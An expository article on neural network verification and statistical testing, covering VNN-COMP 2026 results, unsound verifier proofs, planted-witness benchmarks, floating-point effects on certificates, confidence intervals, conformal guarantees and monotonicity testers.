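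A complete verifier can prove that the toy reward is monotone in quality for lengths up to 2.9, but the property fails just outside that domain. Suppose the organisers accept lengths up to 0.0001 over the limit. The answers (2.9999, 2.9001) and (3, 2.9001), written as (quality, length), then become an admissible pair. They score 2.9999 and 2.9998, so the better answer scores lower.

Tolerances affect relational properties more, because these properties often require parts of the two inputs to be equal. For example, the score q − l, which rewards quality and penalises length, is monotone in quality. But if the two lengths only have to match to within 0.0001, the inputs (2, 1) and (2, 1.0001) count as a counterexample, because the quality is the same and the score falls from 1 to 0.9999. A similar pair would count as a counterexample for any score that decreases with length.

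The 2026 competition therefore treated inputs and outputs differently:

| Inputs | Recomputed outputs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| satisfy the specification exactly | satisfy it exactly | earns points and refutes other tools' proofs |
| satisfy the specification exactly | satisfy it only within 0.0001 | earns points but refutes no proof |
| satisfy the specification exactly | miss it by more than 0.0001 | incorrect |
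| miss the specification | any | incorrect |

The toy monotonicity query shows why a near miss should not refute a proof. A pair satisfies the query if it meets the input constraints and r(q, l) > r(q′, l). Entering the same answer twice meets every input constraint and gives a drop of exactly 0, which is within 0.0001 of a positive drop. Such a pair exists for every scoring function, monotone or not. On a query written this way, it would still earn points under the 2026 rule, so a tool's count of credited witnesses could include some that don't show a violation.

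The organisers also fixed the version of ONNX Runtime and ran every replay on a CPU rather than a GPU, which makes the verdicts repeatable. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts still depend on the software, because ONNX Runtime rounds numbers too. A witness extremely close to the boundary may still pass in one environment and fail in another.

Users who write their own queries can avoid most of this trouble by asking for a larger violation than rounding could produce. In the toy query, they could require the score to drop by more than 0.001. The verifier could still return the pair (2.9, 3) and (3, 3), whose drop of 0.1 is about 400,000 times the spacing between 32-bit numbers of that size. If it instead reports that no such pair exists, it has proved the slightly weaker rule that raising quality never lowers the score by more than 0.001.

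### A proof with nothing to replay

When a tool reports that a property holds, the competition accepts the answer unless another tool produces a valid witness. The table shows the main-track results for 2026, in order of final place.

| Tool | Witnesses | Proofs | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
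| NeuralSAT | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The last column combines bad or missing witnesses with proofs that another tool refuted. False proofs that no tool refuted are still counted in the "Proofs" column. Five tools had no incorrect results, which is encouraging, but some of their proofs could still be false.

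The word "proof" also covers different kinds of evidence. For some large networks, NNV has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, SobolBox received credit for nine of its unsound "holds" answers and had two incorrect results. No other tool proved more than eight properties on that benchmark.

A more striking case is a benchmark of 200 robustness queries about vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same architecture as language models. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties hold, while the competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved only 123. No tool found a witness, so ACT received full credit. Its answers may all be correct, but the competition was unlikely to expose any wrong ones, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which a strong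 attack found a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that a verifier called Marabou reported every property in the vision transformer benchmark from 2023 as proved, and no other tool could produce a witness. Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a fault in the way it used an external solver.

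### Networks with planted witnesses

Zhou and colleagues trained networks that break a property at points chosen in advance, so that they could test verifiers without relying on another tool to find a witness. If a verifier reports that such a property is proved, it must be wrong.

Zhou and colleagues used small classifiers with between 10 and 75 input numbers. Each property states that the network gives the same, correct label throughout a small box around some input. Near the edge of the box, they chose a random point that the network should label wrongly. The difficulty was hiding these points from the quick gradient search that most verifiers run first. If that search found a witness, the verifier would answer "violated", and the part of the program that produces proofs would go untested.

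Training then had two conflicting aims: the network had to mislabel the planted point and label the rest of the box correctly. It had to mislabel the point by only a small margin, because a large error would create a slope for a gradient search to follow. Zhou and colleagues attacked the network in every round of training and trained it to label the points the attack found correctly. Because the network tended to lose what it had learned from earlier points, they retrained it on the attack points from the last 300 rounds. In a test that used only the newest points, no witness stayed hidden.

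Zhou and colleagues planted ten witnesses in each of 26 networks and then tried to find them with much stronger attacks, including one with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each. They kept only the 206 of 260 cases where these attacks found nothing. In two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points lay on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from an input that the network labelled correctly. The faulty regions were therefore tiny compared with the boxes, which extended 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction. They also included 260 ordinary properties without planted witnesses, so that a developer could not assume that every property was false.

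Three established verifiers produced false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on two networks with average pooling, which contained ten planted witnesses between them. When the tools split the problem by the state of each unit, both declared all ten properties proved. When they split the input ranges instead, α,β-CROWN gave seven false proofs and NeuralSAT gave four.
- The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs for the 30 planted witnesses in one network with tanh units and two vision transformers.

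PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, although neither could handle the vision transformers. No verifier gave a false proof for the fully connected networks or for the plain convolutional networks with ReLU units.

Zhou and colleagues traced the average-pooling errors to the software that computed the bounds, which treated a layer's kernel size and stride as always equal. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and outputs the mean of the pixels inside it. The kernel size is the window's width, and the stride is the distance it moves at each step. When the two are equal, the windows sit side by side and each pixel counts once, but with a smaller stride the windows overlap and some pixels count several times. When the kernel size and stride differed, the software gave wrong bounds without any warning.

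That software was auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use. The two tools therefore made the same mistake on the same networks, so a cross-check would have shown them agreeing. Agreement between verifiers is good evidence only if they don't share the code that could be wrong. The developers of auto_LiRPA fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its connection to the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

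A verifier that passes this test could still have serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues showed this by deliberately breaking α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and running them on four of the networks. In one experiment, they shrank the input ranges and the computed bounds towards the values for the unperturbed input. The first false proof appeared only when they shrank them by 26%. In another, they made the tools discard a random share of the new subproblems at each step of branch and bound. No false proof appeared on any of the four networks until the share reached 38%.

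The 2026 competition included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 properties of two larger networks. α,β-CROWN found 45 witnesses, gave 14 proofs and had one incorrect result. Vibecheck found only 39 witnesses but had no incorrect results, so it won the benchmark. NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results, which gave it a negative score. SuperSimple, which looks for witnesses only by gradient search, found none. Since α,β-CROWN also starts with a gradient search, the more compute-intensive steps that follow probably found most of its 45 witnesses.

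### A verified checker and the wrong arithmetic

Even a verifier without bugs can give a false assurance if its proof assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a checker whose developers had formally proved it correct. The checker calculates with exact fractions, so it never rounds.

The checker decides whether small changes to an image could alter a classifier's answer. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the image changes. If the leading class's score exceeds every other class's by more than this constant times the largest permitted change, no permitted change can alter the answer. This argument is correct for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, but the checker's developers had pointed out that it might not hold for one that rounds.

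Murray looked for pairs of images that refuted the checker's certificates when the network ran in 32-bit arithmetic. For each of three normally trained image classifiers, a search quickly found 30 such pairs, but the images in each pair differed by at most about 0.000002. The certificates people would use in practice allow changes of 0.141 to 0.3. At those sizes, a search over ordinary digital images found no false certificates for the three networks.

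The result changed when Murray modified the networks. An attacker who controls a network's weights can add 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancel the addition in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the checker's Lipschitz constants stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic it destroys information, because numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart. Adding 0.03 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0.

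The modified network for handwritten digits classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before the modification. The checker certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the certified images. For a similar network trained on colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Both counts of counterexamples are minimums because the search can miss some.

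A proof in exact arithmetic is probably good enough for a network that its owner trained in the usual way, unless the property holds by a tiny margin. It is much weaker evidence about a network from someone with a reason to cheat. Murray calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs and requires the leading class to be ahead by that much more. The new certifier rejects every certificate that the counterexamples refuted. Murray proved the method correct in the proof assistant Rocq, but not the Python program that carries it out.

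### Proofs that another program can check

A more general remedy is to make the verifier write down its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. For ReLU networks, each part of the proof can be simple, because only linear inequalities remain once the verifier has fixed which units are on and off. If these inequalities have no common solution, Farkas's lemma guarantees that the verifier can multiply some of them by suitable numbers and add the results to get a contradiction. The checker then needs only arithmetic to confirm the contradiction, even though the verifier may have searched for a long time to find the numbers.

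The toy reward with lengths up to 2.9 has a proof of this kind. The verifier must rule out four cases to show that no pair with q ≤ q′ has a positive drop.

| Penalty at (q, l) | Penalty at (q′, l) | A positive drop requires | The constraints add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | q − q′ > 0 | q − q′ ≤ 0 |
| off | on | q + q′ + 2l > 11.8 | q + q′ + 2l ≤ 11.8 |
| on | off | q + q′ + 2l < 11.8 | q + q′ + 2l ≥ 11.8 |
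| on | on | q′ − q > 0 | q′ − q ≤ 0 |

When only the second penalty is on, q + l ≤ 5.9 because the first penalty is off. The domain also gives q′ ≤ 3 and l ≤ 2.9. Adding the three inequalities gives q + q′ + 2l ≤ 11.8, which contradicts the requirement for a positive drop. When only the first penalty is on, q + l ≥ 5.9 must be multiplied by 2 before adding q′ − q ≥ 0, which gives q + q′ + 2l ≥ 11.8.

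The checker has to confirm that the four cases cover every possibility and that each sum is right. Its result doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers. A bug in that search can make the verifier slow or make it stop without an answer, but a correct checker will still reject a false proof.

The checker must also build the constraints from the network file. If it used the verifier's description of the network, a mistake like the one in average pooling would go unnoticed, because the arithmetic would be correct but would describe a different network. Such a proof solves Murray's problem only if its constraints allow for rounding. Proofs can become very long, since they need an entry for every case that branch and bound couldn't merge or skip.

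In 2022, Isac and colleagues introduced a verifier that produces such proofs. Zhou and colleagues note that the approach was tied to one verifier and so couldn't test the others. NeuralSAT's developers have since worked on proof generation too. According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-COMP's organisers have a long-term goal of requiring proofs from every tool.

Competitions for verifiers of ordinary software already check evidence for both answers. Beyer and Strejček, in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe a competition with 61 verifiers for C programs and 16 separate validators, which are programs that check the verifiers' evidence. The validators examined 229,118 witnesses. In that field, "witness" also covers evidence that a program is correct, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop and makes the proof easier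 to reconstruct. Because validators can have bugs too, the organisers also gave them 135 handmade witnesses with known verdicts.

### Testing the verifier on known answers

Users who can't get a checkable proof can at least test the verifier on problems whose answers they know. The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP supplies such problems. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, generated 50 logical formulas with a solution and 50 without, and turned each into a ReLU network for which a witness exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The same link between formulas and networks makes verification hard in the worst case. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly, while CORA made one mistake and SuperSimple made 14.

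Manino and colleagues built a larger test, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, for tools that verify a network's program code and take rounding into account. It contains 912 problems, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. For some of the small functions, they established the correct answer by trying every input, which is feasible because a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values. For many larger problems, they constructed the network so that they knew the answer.

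On one benchmark, eight leading software verifiers on average answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no definite answer to the rest. About one in five definite answers was wrong. Tools that in principle handle rounding are not yet a reliable replacement for those that ignore it. But publishing such tests seems to help, since most of the tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

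A verifier should also be tested on the kind of fault its user is worried about. Soni requires every property in a test suite to come with deliberately broken models, and the suite fails if the checker accepts one of them. Someone checking a scoring network for monotonicity could do the same by adding a penalty like the one in the toy reward, strong enough to lower the score in one corner of the domain. If the verifier still reports the altered network as monotone, its report on the original cannot be trusted.

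ACT checks the bounds it calculates, without needing known answers, by running the network on sample inputs and comparing each unit's value with its bounds. Correct bounds must contain every value the network can produce, apart from rounding, so a single value clearly outside them reveals a bug. But the check can only catch errors that affect the sampled inputs, and ACT still had ten incorrect results in 2026.

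## What does a statistical test establish about violations?

In a statistical test, the tester draws inputs at random, runs the function on each, and counts how many break the rule. The fraction that break it is an estimate of the violation rate. The test needs no verifier, so it can be used even on functions far too large for a complete verifier.

### One function, many rates

A function has no violation rate until someone chooses a distribution. The toy reward, r(q, l) = q − 2·max(0, q + l − 5.9), gives better answers lower scores only where quality and length add up to more than 5.9. On the square of values from 0 to 3, this region is a triangle in the top corner with two sides of length 0.1. Its area is 0.005, and the area of the square is 9, so the triangle covers 1/1800 of the square. If a tester picks points uniformly and checks whether the slope in q is negative, the violation rate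 is 1 in 1,800. Other ways of drawing inputs give other rates for the same reward:

| What the tester draws | Violation rate for monotonicity in q |
|---|---|
| a uniform point on the full square | 1 in 1,800 |
| a uniform point with quality and length both between 2.5 and 3 | 1 in 50 |
| a uniform point with length at most 2.9 | 0 |
| two uniform qualities and one shared uniform length | 1 in 40,500 |

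The rate in the last row is much lower than in the first because a random pair breaks the rule only if the higher quality falls in the triangle and the lower one is close to it. A reported rate for a relational property therefore means little unless the tester also explains how they formed the pairs.

The same applies to language models. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on them, gives the example of a rule that responses should be safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. Everyday prompts would give a different probability. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix a single prompt, so the only randomness is in how the model picks each word. They sampled one model's answers to the same prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random those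 picks are, and found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

### From a count to an interval

Suppose that k of n independent draws break the rule. The natural estimate of the rate is k/n, but another sample would give a different count, so the tester also needs an interval. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution. For an upper limit at 95% confidence, it finds the rate p at which k or fewer violations would occur with a probability of exactly 5%:

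Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0, …, k

Higher rates would make such a low count even less likely, so the method rules them out.

If the tester found no violations, only the term for i = 0 remains, and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The upper limit is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent draws contain no violation, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 draws without a violation, the limit is 0.299%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which splits the permitted error between the lower and upper limits. Their 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n, which gives 0.37% for 1,000 draws.

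The 95% describes how often the method works. If the true rate were 0.3% or more, at most about 5% of such tests would end without a violation. Assigning a 95% probability to the rate lying in the interval, as people often do, requires a prior belief about the rate. With a uniform prior, the limit after 1,000 draws without a violation is 1 − 0.05^(1/1001), which also rounds to 0.299%.

When the sample contains violations, the method also gives a lower limit on the violation rate. For example, 10,000 points drawn uniformly from the toy square should include five or six in the faulty triangle. If a tester finds six, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.022% to 0.13%, which includes the true rate of 0.056%.

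A more familiar interval is k/n plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution. With no violations, the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only zero, even after three draws. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They also consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary and recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. But when claiming that violations are rare, it is safer to use an upper limit that is slightly too high than one that is too low.

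### A thousand points on the toy reward

A tester who checks the toy reward's slope at 1,000 points drawn uniformly at random has a (1 − 1/1800)^1000, or 57%, chance of missing the triangle. If all the points miss it, the tester reports with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.3%. The report is true, but the toy reward is not monotone, and the tester would have reported the same thing about a reward that was.

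A larger sample makes a miss less likely. The tester needs 5,391 uniform points for a 95% chance of at least one hit, or about 121,000 if the test uses random pairs. The same calculation gives the number of clean draws needed to rule out a particular rate:

| Rate to rule out | Clean draws for 95% confidence | Clean draws for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
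| 1 in 1,800 | 5,391 | 12,431 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence level takes fairly few extra draws, but halving the limit on the violation rate doubles the number of draws. Three million runs of an ACAS Xu network take about 40 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a minute. Three million runs of a reward model with billions of parameters take far more computation, and someone also has to produce three million answers for it to score. Sampling methods designed for very rare violations can reduce the number of runs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues compute a guaranteed range for the probability instead of a confidence interval.

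Small samples don't give a useful lower limit either. Nazeri and colleagues point out that it stays at zero until the first violation appears, which can take a very large number of draws. The upper limit can also jump when a violation appears. If 1,000 clean draws are followed by a violation on the next draw, the one-sided upper limit rises from 0.30% to 0.47%.

### A sampled violation is a witness

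A single violation in the sample proves the property false, whatever the confidence level or distribution. Suppose one of the random points is (2.97, 2.98), written as (quality, length). The toy reward gives it 2.87. Raising the quality to 2.99 at the same length lowers the reward to 2.85, so the two answers form a monotonicity witness. The tester only has to store it. Readers can't replay the violations in a report of "6 violations in 10,000 draws" unless it includes the inputs, or the random seed and code that produced them.

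According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier NNV began each problem in the 2026 competition by running the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs, and tried to prove the property only if none of them violated it.

Sampling still cannot prove that no violation exists, and even a known violation rate of exactly zero would not prove it. The toy reward's rate is zero when the tester draws only lengths up to 2.9, but the rule fails on the full square. Other violations occupy so little of the domain that no realistic sample would include them. Plain random sampling would have had little chance of finding the witnesses that Zhou and colleagues hid from gradient attacks.

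Training against violations at sampled points doesn't rule out violations elsewhere either. *GC-ART* (2026) describes a method that learns tone curves, which adjust the brightness of an image before a classifier sees it. A curve should never fall, so the training penalises any drop between neighbouring points on a grid of 32. The paper notes that this doesn't guarantee monotonicity, since a curve can still dip between grid points.

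Liu and colleagues estimated a similar penalty from batches of 1,024 random points. If a network had a fault as small as the toy reward's, about 57% of these batches would miss the faulty region, and the penalty would do nothing to correct the fault on those batches. With their original penalty, the lowest slope in the domain was always slightly below zero after training. They added a small positive constant to the penalty and kept increasing the penalty's weight until a verifier confirmed that the network was monotone.

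### What each approach assumes

A verifier's proof covers only the network file and formula the user supplied, and it may not hold for a program that rounds numbers.

A tester can avoid some of these problems by running the deployed program itself, including its rounding, without inspecting its internals. In Nazeri and colleagues' method, the rule can be anything that labels an answer harmful or harmless, such as a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and doesn't have to be a formula. The measured violation rate then includes any labeling mistakes.

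The draws have to be independent. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of a reading test with several questions about each passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. The same can happen in a test of a reward model. Suppose a tester builds 1,000 pairs of answers from 50 prompts, 20 pairs per prompt, and finds no violations. The formula for independent draws gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the violation rate. But if all the pairs for a prompt tend to pass or fail together, the test is closer to one with 50 draws, for which the limit is 5.8%.

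The distribution must also match the inputs the function will meet in use, which is difficult for systems that influence their own inputs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that a trained policy's actions help determine which situations it encounters next. A violation rate measured on one policy's situations may therefore be wrong for another policy. Similarly, optimising a language model against a reward model changes the answers the reward model has to score. A proof for the whole domain, however, remains valid however the inputs shift within that domain.

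### When the count misleads

The Clopper–Pearson interval assumes that the tester chose the sampling plan in advance and kept to it. Searching for violations breaks this assumption. Suppose a tester draws 500 uniform points on the toy square, then draws another 500 from the small square where quality and length are both between 2.9 and 3. The faulty triangle covers half of the small square, so about 250 of the 1,000 points will break the rule. Treating all 1,000 points as one uniform sample would give an estimated rate of 25%, about 450 times the true one. The violations are all valid witnesses, but the tester has to estimate the rate from the first 500 points alone.

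A test can also underestimate the violation rate. If developers use a sample to find and repair faults and then test the repaired function on the same sample, a clean result is weak evidence about other inputs, so they need to test on a newly drawn sample.

Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of wrongly approving a scoring network. Suppose a tester will approve a network once the 95% upper limit on its violation rate falls below 0.3%. This happens after about 1,000 draws with no violation, 1,580 with one, or 2,100 with two. If the true rate is exactly 0.3%, a tester who fixes any one of these sample sizes in advance approves the network about 5% of the time. A tester who checks at all three points and stops once the limit is low enough approves it about 9% of the time.

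Testing repeatedly as data accumulate raises the chance of a false positive. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports a simulation in which a tester checked fair coins for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips. Each check had a nominal error rate of 5%, but the tester declared 16.5% of the coins biased. In *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a simulated monitor compared game-playing agents whose true difference was zero. It recomputed a 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards, and stopped when the interval excluded zero or after 5,000 hands. It reported a difference in 61% of 2,000 runs, and half of these false reports came within 59 hands.

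A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that avoids this problem. With the chosen probability, all of the intervals contain the true value at once, so the tester can look after every draw and stop at any time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that divides the permitted error δ among all sample sizes, with 6δ/(π²n²) for size n. These shares add up to δ. Combined with a general bound for averages called Hoeffding's inequality, the interval at size n is the observed rate plus or minus

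√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

At 95% confidence and 1,000 draws, the margin is plus or minus 9.5 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a rate near 0.1%. Sharper sequences exist, but a tester who needs only a few looks at the data can plan them in advance and divide the allowed error among them. With five looks, each uses 99% confidence, and the upper limit on the violation rate after n draws without a violation rises from about 3/n to 4.6/n.

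The permitted error can be divided among several properties in the same way. If a tester checks 20 properties on separate samples and gives each a 95% limit, the probability that at least one limit is wrong can be as high as 64%. Giving each property a twentieth of the permitted error keeps that probability to at most 5%, and the limit after 1,000 clean draws rises only from 0.3% to 0.6%. This correction doesn't require the tests to be independent. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses it to compare many candidate prompts on the same labelled data. A tester who tries 20 scoring networks and keeps the one that looks best also needs this correction.

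### What conformal methods promise

Some verifiers have a sampling mode based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample to construct a set that will probably contain the next output. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe this mode in the latest version of NNV, for networks that are too large for its ordinary analysis. It works as follows:

1. NNV draws inputs from a stated distribution and trains a small ReLU network to imitate the large one.
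2. It computes a set that contains every output the small network can produce on the domain.
3. It draws a fresh calibration sample and measures how far apart the two networks' outputs are on each input.
4. It picks one of the largest of these errors and enlarges the set by that amount.
5. If the enlarged set contains no forbidden output, NNV reports that the property holds.

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) developed a variant that needs no training because it replaces the small network with a shape drawn around sampled outputs.

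The guarantee has two parts. Coverage is the probability that a new input's output falls inside the set, and confidence is the probability that the calibration sample produces a set with the required coverage. A weaker guarantee averages over both the new input and the calibration sample. For 99.9% coverage on average, 999 calibration inputs are enough if NNV enlarges the set by the largest error. But a calibration sample of that size has only a 63% chance of giving a set with at least 99.9% coverage. Tumlin and colleagues wanted 99.9% confidence in 99.9% coverage, which took 9,230 calibration inputs. They tested three randomly chosen properties of TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. NNV reported that all three hold and took about two minutes for each.

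As Tumlin and colleagues make clear, the set may omit the outputs of some inputs, so a result of "holds" means only that the violation rate is at most 0.1%, with 99.9% confidence. Plain counting gives the same bound after 6,905 draws without a violation, and it does not require a small network or a set. With one set, however, a tester can check several rules about the outputs without dividing the error among them, because a single coverage guarantee applies to all of them.

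Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, warn against treating conformal guarantees as estimates of a violation rate. In their example, every draw is either safe or unsafe, and the calibration sample has two draws. With one choice of settings, the method predicts "safe or unsafe" if both calibration draws were unsafe, and "safe" otherwise. If 30% of all draws are unsafe, it predicts "safe" 91% of the time, and that prediction is wrong for 30% of new draws. The other 9% of the time, its prediction rules nothing out, so it cannot be wrong and still counts towards the promised confidence.

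NNV's verdict still has some value, because NNV would rarely report "holds" for a network whose true violation rate is above 0.1%. For such a network, any set without forbidden outputs must have less than 99.9% coverage, and at most 0.1% of calibration samples produce a set with coverage that low. This argument requires the user to choose the coverage and confidence before seeing the data, and Coppola and Mazo criticise earlier work on control systems for choosing them afterwards. To estimate the violation rate itself, they recommend counting violations and using a binomial interval.

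The guarantee covers only new inputs from the distribution the calibration sample came from. NNV3's documentation, in *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, lists this as a limitation compared with worst-case proofs. Someone who deliberately looks for a bad input is not drawing from that distribution, so the 99.9% does not apply to what they find.

The calibration sample can contain a violation even when the verdict is "holds". The figure of 9,230 inputs applies when the set is enlarged by the second-largest error, as in the documentation's examples. One calibration output can then lie outside the set, and it may be forbidden. In a check of the toy reward's slope with 9,230 uniform points, exactly one point would land in the faulty triangle about 3% of the time. Checking each calibration input against the rule takes almost no computation and would identify that point as a witness.

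## Can one check give both a witness and a violation rate?

Plain sampling estimates the violation rate but can miss rare violations, while a complete verifier finds a witness but doesn't measure the rate. Several intermediate methods choose inputs more cleverly than plain sampling, and most also measure how common violations are.

### Testing pairs for monotonicity

Computer scientists have studied monotonicity in a simple setting since the late 1990s. A function f takes n features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1, for example to refuse or approve a loan. It is monotone if changing features from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Its distance to monotonicity is the smallest share of inputs whose outputs must change to make f monotone.

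A monotonicity tester is an algorithm that runs f on a small number of inputs and then accepts or rejects f. Under the definition in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the tester must accept a monotone function with probability at least 2/3, and reject a function whose distance from monotonicity is ε or more with probability at least 2/3. If f is not monotone but its distance is below ε, either answer is allowed.

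*On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric type Theorems* (Khot, Minzer and Safra, 2015) describes a pair tester for checking whether a function f is monotone. It picks two inputs x and y, where y has a 1 wherever x does and at least one more, and rejects only if f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0. Every rejection therefore comes with a witness, and a monotone function always passes. Acceptance means only that f is probably close to monotone.

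The oldest pair tester is the edge tester, which Goldreich and colleagues introduced in 1998. It picks a random pair of inputs that differ in exactly one feature. If a share p of all such pairs break the rule, the distance ε satisfies

p/2 ≤ ε ≤ n·p

The lower limit holds because repairing a broken pair means changing at least one of its two outputs, and each input belongs to only n pairs. The upper limit comes from repairing the function one feature at a time, swapping the two outputs of every pair that differs only in that feature and breaks the rule. This fixes every pair for that feature and never increases the number of broken pairs for another feature, so the function is monotone after n rounds. The swaps change at most two outputs for each pair broken at the start, or at most a share n·p of all inputs.

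A run without a violation therefore gives an upper limit on the distance. If N random pairs all pass, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, so the distance is below about 3n/N. With 100 features, about 30,000 pairs must all pass to show that the distance is below 1%.

### Longer jumps find some faults sooner

Suppose a lender's function approves an applicant exactly when one particular feature is 0, although a 1 is supposed to count in the applicant's favour. The distance is 1/2, the maximum, but only pairs that differ in that feature break the rule. With 100 features, that is 1 pair in 100, so the edge tester needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of finding a witness.

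Khot and colleagues analyzed a path tester, which changes several features from 0 to 1 at once. It picks the number of changes at random from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about the square root of the number of features. With 100 features, it changes at most 8 at once, which gives an 8% chance of changing the faulty feature. Averaged over the four possible numbers of changes, the chance is 3.75% per pair, so 79 pairs are enough.

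Longer jumps can still miss the fault. Most inputs have n/2 features equal to 1, give or take about √n, and the fault may occur only among these typical inputs. If the lender approves everyone with an unusually high number of 1s, a long jump from a typical input lands on an approval and reveals no violation.

Khot and colleagues proved that the path tester needs at most about √n/ε² pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with n/ε for the edge tester. The path tester's guarantee is better when ε exceeds roughly 1/√n, which is 10% for 100 features. For smaller ε, the edge tester is the safer choice.

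Chen and colleagues showed that no tester can use far fewer than √n runs, even if it chooses each input based on earlier outputs. For any constant c > 0, there is a fixed distance at which every tester needs a number of runs at least proportional to n^(1/2−c). Their proof uses two families of functions that divide the typical inputs into many small regions. In the first family, the function is constant within each region and monotone overall. In the second, the output in each region equals either a secret feature or its opposite, and the secret feature is the same in every region. A tester can tell the families apart only by changing the secret feature while staying inside a region. Each run can change only about √n features before it leaves the region, so trying most of the n features takes about √n runs.

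Learned scores usually have features with more than two values and outputs that are not just 0 or 1. *A d^(1/2+o(1)) Monotonicity Tester for Boolean Functions on d-Dimensional Hypergrids* (2023) extends the theory to features with many levels, and *Isoperimetric Inequalities for Real-Valued Functions with Applications to Monotonicity Testing* (2020) extends it to real-valued outputs. If people use the score only to approve everyone above a cut-off, they can test the resulting yes-or-no decision directly.

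The toy reward shows how the distance differs from a violation rate. At any length above 2.9, the score rises with quality up to a peak and then falls. A monotone function can match at most one point of the falling stretch, so a repair has to change essentially all of it. Together these stretches form the faulty triangle, and the distance to monotonicity in quality is 1/1800. The violation rate for random pairs of qualities is much lower, 1 in 40,500. The gap is wider for the lender's function, which has a distance of 1/2 and a violation rate of 1 in 100 for the edge tester's pairs.

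Measuring the distance accurately is much harder than testing whether it is large. An algorithm that must choose all its inputs in advance can estimate the distance to within a factor of about √n, but doing substantially better takes a number of runs exponential in a power of n.

### Counting every violation

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, ask what share of a domain is unsafe. They treat the domain as a fine grid and count the inputs on which the network breaks the rule. Dividing that count by the total number of inputs gives the violation rate for a uniform distribution.

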